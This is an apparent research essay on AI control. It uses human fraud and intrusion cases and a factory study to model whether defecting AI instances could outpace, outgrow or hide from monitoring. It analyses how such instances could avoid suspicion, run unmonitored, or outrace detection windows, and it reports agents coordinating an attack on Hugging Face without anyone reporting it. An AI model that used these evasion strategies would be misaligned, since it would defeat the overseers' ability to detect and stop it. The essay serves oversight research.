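Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, both waited patiently and moved fast. His hidden bets on the stock market had cost the bank €4.9 billion by the time it closed them in January 2008. The bank's own inspectors published their findings that May in *Mission Green* (2008). The bank had an interest in how the story came out, and it notes that magistrates, the securities regulator and the finance minister held separate inquiries. The inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left, or a trading assistant they suspected of helping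 him. But they criticised the bank's supervision at length, which makes their account more believable.

Kerviel was supposed to balance his trades so that a rise or fall in the market would barely affect the bank. In July 2005 he bet about €10 million on the shares of one company and began entering fictitious trades that made his bets look balanced. His hidden positions reached about €140 million in 2006. In January 2007 his manager resigned, and for two and a half months nobody directly supervised him. By the end of March he had bet €5.6 billion on stock indexes, and in July the total passed €30 billion.

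He closed these index bets by the end of the year with a secret profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he built a new position of €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing that position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit. The whole fraud lasted 30 months, two and a half times the median in ACFE's study.

Kerviel had to work steadily to hide his trading. The inspectors identified 1,071 false entries in the bank's systems, an average of one or two per working day, and seven forged emails. They thought managing the false trades was probably a "major workload" on top of his real job. Kerviel's assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, though the inspectors left the courts to decide whether the assistant knew what they were for. Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays, and a senior manager raised this with him four times. While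 he was away, he could not have replaced the false trades before somebody checked them.

Kerviel's advantage over his colleagues came from ignoring a limit on size, not from being faster in the sense of the speed ratio. He used the same systems as they did, and the same departments checked his trades. His desk was allowed a market risk of €125 million, and his last position was 392 times that.

He also had to hide his success. In 2007 he declared earnings of €43 million, a small fraction of what his secret bets had made. Even that was six times his 2006 figure and should have made his managers suspicious. He attributed €25 million of it to trading with the bank's own money, but the inspectors found that his legitimate strategy could explain only about €3 million. A defecting instance could have a similar problem if it did its assigned work much faster than its monitored copies, because somebody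 might ask how.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors found 74 occasions on which the bank's control staff had noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. The first directly linked occasion was in June 2006, 19 months before the fraud was discovered.

The staff mostly did what their procedures required. They asked about the anomaly, Kerviel gave an explanation or cancelled the trade, and once the discrepancy disappeared, they considered the matter settled. The procedures did not require them to check whether his explanations were true, or to inform their superiors even when the sums were enormous. Kerviel also varied his methods, so the questions came from different people and few of them saw a pattern.

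Some warnings reached people with more authority. In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where he traded, sent the bank two letters about his activity. In one question, Eurex mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion made within two hours. His manager, who was new to running a trading desk, did not react.

The alert that finally exposed Kerviel was nearly dismissed too. On 7 January 2008 the risk department noticed a very large figure caused by eight fictitious trades, which he had used to hide the previous year's profits. An employee asked him about them the next day and later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and by the following morning the risk department considered the problem solved.

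But a different department was using older data to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and on 15 January the same eight trades appeared in its results. This time several people kept asking about them. Kerviel changed his story about who was on the other side of the trades and forged more emails to support it. On 18 January managers decided to contact the bank he had named, and so discovered that the trades did not exist.

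Kerviel stayed hidden for 30 months mainly through patience and quick answers. Speed mattered in the last two and a half weeks, when he built his largest position while his colleagues were still trying to resolve a question about eight trades. More alerts would probably not have helped much, because the bank needed someone to verify an explanation before closing an alert. OpenAI had a similar weakness in June 2026, when staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue.

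### Intruders from outside

People who break into a company's computers have more reason to hurry than insiders do. An employee at a desk looks normal, but intruders have no innocent reason to be there, so anyone who notices them will try to cut off their access at once. In the earlier formula for staying hidden, intruders therefore face a higher risk per second.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this interval the *breakout time* and says it was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

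Some criminals specialise in breaking into computer networks and then pass their access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The figure comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security consultancy that spent over 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025. The time fell largely because the first group increasingly sets up the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work as soon as it arrives.

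Organisations take much longer to notice. Mandiant reports that the median time from break-in to discovery, known as *dwell time*, rose from 11 days to 14. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so are insiders rather than intruders. Mandiant attributes the overall rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in network equipment that ordinary security tools do not cover.

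These figures come from cybersecurity companies, which benefit when customers believe that attackers are fast and hard to find. The companies also mainly see incidents among their own customers. CrowdStrike's figure is an average and Mandiant's is a median, and they describe different incidents, so they shouldn't be combined into a single timeline.

Still, fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. Extra speed helps intruders most against the organisations that defend themselves best. An intruder who spread in 15 minutes instead of 29 would gain almost nothing against an organisation that needs two weeks to notice, but might gain a great deal against one that responds within 20 minutes.

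Intruders' aims seem to determine their pace. A criminal who demands a ransom has to reveal the attack, so there is little point in staying hidden once the damage is done. A spy wants to keep reading, and Kutscher groups insiders with spies as people who try above all to remain. A defecting instance could resemble an insider at its assigned post, where it has an employee's access and excuses. In a rogue deployment it is more like an intruder, because it would have no good explanation for being there.

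### What watching costs the people who obey

Being watched can slow down people who follow the rules, even when they do not have to wait for checks. The earlier figures for AI workers measured only the time spent waiting.

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied this at a plant in southern China, then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Its managers believed in openness. They could see across floors as long as football fields and tell each person's role by hat colour.

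Bernstein first arranged for three Chinese-born students to take jobs on the production lines for a month. Only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. The other workers taught the students quicker ways to work, and then taught them to stop using those methods whenever a manager came into view. Output fell while supervisors watched. Workers said it was easier to hide an improvement than to justify it to engineers who wanted data. The open floor helped them hide their methods because they could see managers coming from far away.

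The visible records were not always reliable either. One student noticed that the person filling in a line's whiteboard wrote 240 units every hour without checking the computer that held the real count.

For the experiment, Bernstein used 16 lines that made USB data cards, each with a day shift and a night shift, for a total of 32 line-shifts. He chose two lines (four line-shifts) at random and hung a curtain around them for five months. He had planned to test more openness, but a worker remarked that a curtain all around the line would make them more productive, so he tried that instead. Managers could no longer see the workers on those lines, but computers still tracked output and quality.

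Behind the curtains, average output rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240. On the other 28 line-shifts, it fell from 219 to 218. The net gain was about 25 units an hour, or 11.5%. Estimates that adjusted for differences between lines were smaller, with the lowest at about 14.5 units, or 7%. These results correspond to a speed ratio *r* of between 1.07 and 1.12.

The experiment ran for a long time but covered few workers. Only two lines had curtains, so something unusual about their crews could have affected the result. Bernstein's most cautious test, which used one average per line before the change and one after, estimated a gain of 21 units, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 40.

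He also considered whether the workers tried harder because they felt special. The night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, yet its output rose by more than the day shift's. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation, although each crew switched between days and nights about once a month.

The workers credited the gain about equally to three changes. They could fix small problems as they arose, try out new ideas before having to explain them, and work without outside interruptions. The first change partly concerns waiting for approval. On one line, managers noticed a bottleneck at once, but two hours passed before the right engineer could authorise a repair. An AI worker that needs a person's approval faces the same sort of delay.

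People under observation also avoid methods they cannot easily defend, an effect that the slowdown formulas leave out. Being watched may not affect an AI worker in itself, but the worker might still learn to avoid unfamiliar methods if its monitors often block them. Measuring how long the checks take would not capture that loss.

Behind the curtain, nobody watched how the workers did the job, but the company still knew how much they produced and how much of it was defective. This gives some support to checking results afterwards instead of controlling each step. The support is limited because these workers broke rules to meet their employer's targets, and since they earned a flat rate, they had little to gain from it personally. The curtain would have hidden sabotage just as well, and Bernstein did not test what happens when some of the people behind it want to do harm.

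### Secrets within the Manhattan Project

Rules that restrict access to information can also slow honest workers. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project compartmentalized information so that most people learned only what they needed for their jobs. Two of the project's leading figures disagreed about how this affected the schedule.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered compartmentalization essential to security and thought it made people more efficient by keeping them focused on their own work. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that an atomic bomb might be possible, thought compartmentalization delayed the bomb. In his view, scientists in different parts of the project held pieces of the same answer and were not allowed to put them together.

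Szilard objected to secrecy between people who were working on the same problem, not to secrecy as such. Before the project began, he had pressed other physicists to postpone publishing their results on uranium, and he eventually persuaded them.

Groves could reply that nobody on the project cared more about time than he did. He told a government hearing in 1954 that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had told him to save even a single day wherever he could. Anyone who thought something would delay the work by a day or more had a duty to telephone Groves without going through their superiors.

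That rule probably helped with delays that people could see, such as a missing delivery or a slow decision. It would have done little about the delay that worried Szilard, because a scientist who does not know that another group has already solved half the problem has no reason to call.

The project happened only once, so it can't be compared with a version without compartments, and each man was defending his own record. Both may have been partly right. Compartments could have kept people focused on well-defined tasks while slowing research that depended on combining ideas. If so, isolating AI workers from one another would slow a company's work only a little when their tasks are separate, but more in research, where one worker's result might save another a week.

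### Where the comparison fails

Some of this evidence is a poor guide to AI instances, partly because a company can run many copies of the same model, and the copies may share one disposition. A dishonest employee who wants help has to recruit colleagues, any of whom might report the plan. If 700 people know about a plot and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. If 700 copies each have the same 1% chance but are so alike that either all of them report it or none do, the chance is 1%.

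Real instances fall between these extremes, but none of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack told a person about it. Tips from colleagues exposed about a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's study, but a company should not count on AI workers to report each other at anything like that rate.

A shared disposition also makes dismissal less useful. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in the study, and each dismissal removed the person who had the motive. If a company stops one defecting instance and starts another copy of the same model, the new copy may have the same motive. The company would have to retrain the model, replace it or change whatever prompted the behaviour.

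Instances also act in seconds. At 20 seconds each, Kerviel's 1,071 false entries would take just under six hours. His scheme ran for 30 months, during which he had to wait for markets to move and renew his false trades as each new round of checks came due. A defecting instance could do the work faster, but it couldn't speed up markets, monthly accounts or other people. How long an AI scheme lasted would depend on how much of it consisted of waiting, so the 12-month median for human fraud is almost useless for predicting it.

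Two other differences favour the AI company. A human worker's employer cannot read the worker's thoughts, and it often deletes the records it does have. Kutscher points out that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, while intruders using one kind of spying software have stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, so the evidence of how they got in is gone by the time they are found. An AI company can store every command that passes through its systems, along with the reasoning its models write down, for as long as it will pay for storage. A rogue deployment might avoid some of this logging, but an instance doing its assigned work would find that difficult.

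A complete record helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. While the fraud at Société Générale was going on, the bank's systems already held the information that inspectors later used to reconstruct more than a thousand false entries within four months of the discovery.

If one copy of a model might be dishonest, an AI company can switch off every copy it can locate, whereas a bank can hardly suspend all its traders for the same reason. The company then also loses the work of the honest copies.

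When a company catches one defecting AI instance, it learns something about all the others, and it can put more copies in the same situation to see how often they do the same thing. After Kerviel's fraud, Société Générale had to search the records of its other trading businesses in Europe, the Americas and Asia for signs of similar methods. It found no other case, because Kerviel's colleagues did not share his dishonesty.

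## When does being faster decide the outcome?

How much speed matters depends on what the two sides are competing to do. Kerviel hid his trades for 30 months without working faster than his colleagues, while a criminal who breaks into a well-defended network may have only minutes to act. Defecting instances might need to do more work than the monitored workers, grow faster than they do, or finish something before anyone stops them.

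The figures for these three contests are illustrative. They are mostly based on two speed ratios from earlier. A 2-second automated check on half of a worker's 30-second steps gives a ratio of 1.03, and half-hour human approvals on one step in fifty give a ratio of 2.2.

### Total work

If defecting instances use a share *s* of the company's computing power and work *r* times as fast as the monitored workers, then

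defecting output / monitored output = *s* · *r* / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 1% and *r* at 2.2, the defecting instances do about 2% as much work as the monitored workers. To match them, the defecting instances would need an *r* of 99. Every 30-second step by a monitored worker would then have to wait 49 minutes for a check, and a company that slowed its workers that much would presumably stop using them. At an *r* of 2.2, the defecting instances could also match the monitored workers by taking 31% of the computing power, but staff would surely notice losing almost a third of their chips.

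Even 2% is probably too high, because monitored workers can do other tasks while they wait for approval.

However, the formula counts everything the monitored workers produce, and most of that has nothing to do with the defecting group. In a contest over security, only work on security counts. If the company devotes a share *m* of its computing power to the contested task, the ratio becomes *s* · *r* / *m*. With an *m* of 2%, the defecting group does about half as much as the company's security workers at an *r* of 1.03, but 10% more at 2.2, so the oversight tax changes who is ahead. The company could reverse this by moving a few per cent of its other workers onto the problem, but only once somebody has noticed it.

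### Compounding growth

A speed advantage matters more if each side can reinvest what it produces. Suppose that the monitored side's resources grow exponentially at a rate *g*, and that the defecting side's grow at *r* · *g* because it works *r* times as fast. A group that starts with 1% of the total then draws level after

ln(99) / (*g* · (*r* − 1))

where ln(99), about 4.6, is the natural logarithm of the 99-to-1 gap between them. If *g* is 1 a year, the monitored side multiplies its resources by about 2.7 every year, and the two contests compare as follows:

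| Speed ratio *r* | Work done by 1% of the chips, compared with the other 99% | Time for 1% to draw level by growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 1.0% | about 140 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 9.2 years |
| 2.2 | 2.2% | 3.8 years |
| 13 | 13% | 4.6 months |

(The first row uses the unrounded ratio, 31/30.) Replacing automated checks with slow human approvals roughly doubles the defecting group's relative output, but cuts the time it needs to catch up from longer than a lifetime to less than four years. Hiding has an equally large effect in the other direction, since a group with an *r* of 2.2 that spends half its time on it has a net advantage of only 1.1 and needs 46 years to catch up.

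Defecting instances inside a company may not be able to grow like this. The company gains computing power by earning money, attracting investors and buying chips, none of which a hidden group can do openly. The group can only take computing power the company already has, so however fast it works, it can't grow beyond what it can take unnoticed.

The group might instead find better algorithms and so do more with the same chips. But this requires computing power to test ideas as well as researchers' labour, as Cotra explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A group that works 2.2 times as fast with the same chips for experiments would make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast, and the 3.8 years would become 9.5.

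Even that is too favorable to the defecting group, because the growth formula assumes that a small group improves as quickly, in proportion to its size, as a large one. A group with a hundredth of the chips can test only about a hundredth as many ideas. It could copy the company's discoveries as they appear, which would help it avoid falling further behind but wouldn't close the gap.

A group can grow faster by recruiting existing instances. In July the agents' main message board drew in about 1,200 agents within five days. OpenAI had already launched them, so the group did not have to build or power any. But recruitment ends when no suitable instances remain, and OpenAI still controlled every chip the recruits ran on.

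A copy that escaped from the company with its weights could rent computers and try to earn money, so it would have a better chance of compounding its resources. But it would no longer have the company's chips, and might start with far less than 1% of the company's computing power.

### A race against detection

Many harmful plans do not require a defecting group to match the company's output or growth. The group only has to finish before somebody stops it. The number of steps each instance can take is

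steps = detection window / time per step

At 30 seconds a step, a defecting instance can take 60 steps in a 30-minute window and about 20,000 in a week. These totals are the same however many monitored workers there are, and whether those workers take 30 seconds a step or an hour.

The speed ratio still measures how much the instance gained by escaping the checks. With human approvals and an *r* of 2.2, it would have completed 27 steps in the half-hour instead of 60. The extra 33 steps change the outcome only if the plan needs 28 to 60 steps, because a shorter plan would succeed at either speed and a longer one at neither.

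In practice, nobody knows when detection will come. Suppose it is equally likely at every moment and takes half an hour on average. At full speed, a plan of 60 steps then has a 37% chance of finishing before it is detected, but at the monitored pace it has only an 11% chance. If detection takes a week on average, the chances are 99.7% and 99.3%, so pace barely matters for a plan this short. Speed therefore matters most when the plan takes about as long as the company needs to notice it.

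Extra instances can help more than extra speed if parts of the plan can run in parallel. One instance needs eight hours and 20 minutes for 1,000 steps. If only 100 of those steps must be done in sequence, a hundred instances can share the other 900 and finish in about 55 minutes, roughly nine times as fast. Avoiding the human approvals would have made a single instance only 2.2 times as fast.

The monitored workers' speed matters when they do the detecting or the repairs. Suppose a defecting group needs 100 steps to exploit a security hole, and the company's AI workers need 60 steps to find and close it. Without checks, both take 30 seconds per step, and the workers start ten minutes after the group. The group finishes in 50 minutes. Counting from when the group starts, the workers finish in 41 minutes if *r* is 1.03, but in 76 minutes if *r* is 2.2. They finish before the group as long as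 *r* is below about 1.33.

If the workers start a day late, they lose at any value of *r*. OpenAI took 12 days to recognise its agents' part in the July attack, so quicker repairs by its AI workers would not have stopped it. As companies learn to notice trouble within minutes, delays to the workers who respond will matter more. A company could exempt those workers from approvals, but a defecting instance among them would then escape approvals too.

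### Can the majority copy the minority?

Christiano's strategy-stealing argument is about a larger contest, for influence over the long-run future. The name comes from game theory, where a proof can show that one player does at least as well as another by considering what would happen if the first used the second's strategy. The first player doesn't have to learn that strategy by watching the second.

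Suppose an AI system with its own aims controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could pursue influence in the way that works best for the AI. By symmetry, every group should do as well as the AI, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence. They need this influence to be flexible, like money or computing power, because they may not yet know what they want to do with it.

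The argument builds on theorems in Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, about games in which players divide a fixed prize. Taylor showed that a coalition without a majority has no strategy that serves it well in every symmetric game of this kind. The proof uses a game in which every player picks one of *k* options and those who pick the most popular option share the prize. A majority that agrees on an option always wins, while each outsider has a 1-in-*k* chance of picking the same one. With 100 options, the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they make up nearly half the players.

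In a symmetric game, swapping two players only swaps their rewards. An oversight tax breaks this symmetry because the 99 groups have to wait when the AI does not. If the contest depends only on total work, the damage is small, and at an *r* of 2.2 the majority's share of the work falls from 99% to 97.8%.

Christiano considered the argument a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that people may be unable to make AI pursue their aims at all, which would leave them without an equally capable AI to copy anything with. He also pointed out that people care about more than influence. If the AI spends everything on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. A company has the same weakness when most of its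 AI workers are writing products and only a few are working on security.

Some of Christiano's other exceptions give a minority options that the majority can't or won't copy. An AI that doesn't need people could threaten to release a plague, and one that doesn't mind destroying the world could take productive risks that others refuse. AIs whose aims are easy to state might cooperate more closely than people do. Christiano was not very worried about recklessness or poor coordination, but the July attack suggests that coordination may matter inside a company. The attacking agents shared what they learned, although OpenAI had tried to isolate each agent.

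Wei Dai, who had suggested some of these exceptions to Christiano, replied that human oversight itself could prevent the copying. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that it is gaining better positions but be unable to do the same without letting their own AI choose every move. Christiano answered that an AI loyal to people would not need to observe its rival's strategy, because it could find a good one by the same means. This works if people let their AI act on what it finds, but if they insist on understanding each plan first, the rival gains time whenever a plan is hard to explain.

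Two participants in an older online debate about careful and reckless AI projects disagreed about how much caution slows a project. One guessed that care might reduce productivity by only 1%, and thought the careful side could wait out so small a gap. At that rate, reckless projects that began with 10% of the world's resources would have only about 11% after the economy had grown a thousandfold. The other thought that explaining an improvement to a human overseer and waiting for a decision could easily take more effort than inventing it.

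The first participant replied that overseers don't need to ask for explanations often. If they examine one improvement in 10,000, and the examination takes a hundred times as long as the improvement, it adds only 1% to the average time. In the slowdown formula, a very small *f* offsets a very large *d*. The same participant conceded that waiting for human judgement would probably be the main problem if events moved fast.

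Under the growth formula, a larger tax would quickly make waiting less safe. With an *r* of 2.2 instead of 1.01, a reckless side that began with 10% would catch up by the time the careful side had grown about sixfold. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith described an extreme case in which agents with "locust-like" values want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would do the same.

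Copying an opponent's strategy also fails when that strategy is to strike first. One commenter on Christiano's argument gave the example of a slow gunfighter who plans to copy a faster opponent's strategy of shooting first. If a minority can win outright with one move, the argument may fail even if the majority has only a small disadvantage. Secrecy may also make it fail in that case, because the majority can't race an opponent it doesn't know about.

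Christiano noted that a majority usually doesn't need to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority. This is especially true inside a company, which owns the machines and can switch them off. The delays that matter most there are between the first sign of trouble and the decision to act.

### How much is a lead of weeks worth?

A lasting speed advantage gives a group a lead. After 30 days, an instance with an *r* of 1.03 is about a day ahead of a monitored copy that began the same chain of work at the same time. With an *r* of 2.2, the monitored copy would need another 36 days to reach the same point. A pause that applies only to monitored workers also creates a lead. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training might have done so if a rogue deployment had been running elsewhere.

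What such a lead is worth depends on how fast AI is improving, the subject of two METR reports from November 2026. In one, Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it, is the model's *time horizon*. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a lead of *L* months multiplies it by

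2^(*L* / 3.6)

One day of progress then lengthens a model's horizon by about 0.6%, two weeks by 9%, and 36 days by 26%. For a model with a 24-hour horizon, two weeks would add a little over two hours. From 2019 to 2025 horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), so two weeks added only about 5%.

New models arrive in steps, so the value of a lead also depends on its timing. Cotra notes that the estimated horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. A two-week lead could be worth more than a doubling of the horizon if it includes such a release, but might be worth nothing if it doesn't. A rogue deployment normally runs the same models as the monitored workers,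 so it would gain from a release only if it got access to the new model first, or kept using one that the company had restricted.

These percentages depend more on the doubling time than on the horizons themselves, and the doubling time is much more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

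However, the same percentage gain in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time people need, so percentage gains may be more meaningful at today's time horizons than they were for early models.

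A lead probably helps less with messy work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR had AI models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart suggests. If models are weaker at messy work, a few weeks' lead would help a defecting group with a well-defined technical problem, but much less with planning a long campaign against people who are looking for it.

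In the other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or near 3.

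The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, fearing that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the central estimate of two, although the published scores point to some acceleration.

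At twice the old pace, three weeks bring as much progress as six weeks used to. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.6 to 1.7 points every three weeks. The scores of some internal models and public models with the same dates differ by the same amount, and dprkay takes these to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, a three-week lead is worth about as much as having a slightly better version of the current model.

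Cotra calculates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double overall progress, because better algorithms are only one source of progress, experiments limit how fast researchers find them, and the easy discoveries go first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. At that rate, the same three weeks would contain about 30 weeks of research work by the old standard, but produce only about six weeks of progress at the old pace.

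Anthropic achieved this acceleration with monitored workers. A 3% slowdown from automated checks is very small compared with a tenfold gain in labour. By Cotra's square-root rule, removing that slowdown would speed up discovery by only about 1.5%. A defecting group could not expect the tenfold gain for itself, because that gain depends on the company's researchers and on computing power for their experiments.

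Some forecasters expect each week to become more valuable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress to AI. They now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will likely reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

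Faster research would shorten the growth contest for any group able to compete in it. If the monitored side's growth rate doubled and *r* stayed at 2.2, the time to draw level would fall from 3.8 years to 1.9. Faster models would affect the race against detection more directly. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to assess its most serious alerts. In that time, an instance could take 60 steps at 30 seconds each, or 600 if it were ten times as fast.

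## Will companies keep paying for oversight, and can it cost less?

Oversight can fail even if no defecting instance ever outruns it. When a check annoys people enough, some of them turn it off. A defecting instance in one of their sessions then works unwatched without having had to escape, at the same speed as honest copies in other unchecked sessions.

### Checks that people turn off

Many Claude Code users have already turned off its permission checks. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written standing approvals, which let certain commands run without asking the user. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all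 users or only of those with standing approvals, but even in the second case almost a quarter of users had given permission that broad. The share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

A good check loses much of its value when people turn it off. Auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study. If a quarter of sessions ran without it and were just as likely to contain a dangerous command, it would stop only 67% overall. A weaker check that stopped 75% would do better if everybody left it on.

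These figures describe Anthropic's customers, and its own staff have auto mode on by default. But Wiblin said in May 2026 that most people at technology companies who use agents let them inherit all of a person's permissions and act without asking. He thought AI companies might be more careful, but unless they are much stricter, some of their agents can do whatever a research scientist there can.

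Faster checks, such as Claude's auto mode, can bring people back to oversight. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission requests and were drifting towards bypassing them altogether. In late October, Anthropic was preparing to make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

Companies also leave gaps in their oversight. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployments and training runs of its strongest models, and did not monitor every run that used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of these gaps. OpenAI does not say whether it left the gap to save money, but monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored gives a company a reason to be selective.

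### Which cost tempts a company most

Oversight can put a company at a disadvantage in several ways. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished three ways any AI system can be competitive. A system is *performance-competitive* if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, *cost-competitive* if it costs no more to build and run, and *date-competitive* if it can be ready about as soon.

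Kokotajlo was comparing methods for building safe AI, but oversight can also make AI less competitive on performance, cost and date. He counts speed and the ability to work as a group as parts of performance, so a worker that waits for approval or cannot talk to other workers performs less well. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead adds to the cost, and its pauses in training delay the date.

Employees mostly notice the slowdown, because they sit and wait for the agent. The sessions with checks turned off suggest that they readily give up oversight to avoid the wait. For executives, delay is probably the stronger reason to cut oversight, because a company can make up for a 20% overhead by buying more chips but can't recover a lost month.

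OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and about 12 days from 20 September. If the pauses had halted all its progress for those 26 days, OpenAI would have lost about 18% in time horizon at the growth rate METR measured in November. The real loss was smaller because much of the company's research continued.

How much a delay matters depends on the contest, as Kokotajlo illustrated with three scenarios. In the first, the first AI system to pass some threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains control of the future. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system can do twice as much and costs half as much. In the second, billions of AI agents take over the economy over several decades. Being 100 days late hardly matters, but a permanent 20% overhead might. In the third, factions struggle for almost a decade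 and the cleverest AI advisers decide the result, so performance matters most.

Kokotajlo also worried that at least one competitor would always cut corners that careful developers would not, although he thought the gains might be small. The gains do seem small for automated checks. A company that dropped a check with a speed ratio of 1.03 would gain about one day a month. A company that refused to pause after something went wrong would gain far more.

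OpenAI did pause, which is some evidence that a company can resist. Forkast reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". It also quotes Mia Glaese, the head of safety and alignment, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an internal system for further testing. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an employee who called the system "well loved" and said that the decision meant giving up faster work inside the company. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had withdrawn the system, but thought it a bad sign that this counted as good news.

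The summer pause came just after a public embarrassment, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI, or a competitor under less scrutiny, would do after a year without one.

### The case for requiring oversight

Governments could require oversight if companies may be tempted to drop it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for monitoring internal use in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. He thought an AI company was more like a laboratory testing new pathogens, where a failure can spread outside, than a car company, which can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering anybody else. Companies were already using unreleased models to write security code, including code meant to contain those same models.

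At a minimum, Adler wanted companies to log all internal use of their strongest models, analyse the logs for signs of deception and follow up on what they found. He expected they would soon also need real-time controls to intervene in the most urgent interactions. At the time, he found little public evidence that companies did even the minimum. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents has since met much of that minimum.

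Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. AI that automates AI research is worth most to the company that already leads, so a leader may prefer to keep its best model to itself. Outsiders would then know least about the most important models. Stix and colleagues feared that a deceptive model could gather resources while doing research, and that a company could quietly accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

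They noted that other industries do not wait for a product to go on sale. Rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides already cover risk assessment and access during development. For AI, they recommended five measures:

- tests for deceptive behaviour, and controls on it, before a company uses a model internally
- rules on which staff and systems may use the model, and for what
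- a technical team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it
- confidential reports to selected staff and government agencies
- emergency plans drawn up with governments

Stix and colleagues addressed these measures to companies, and suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for information.

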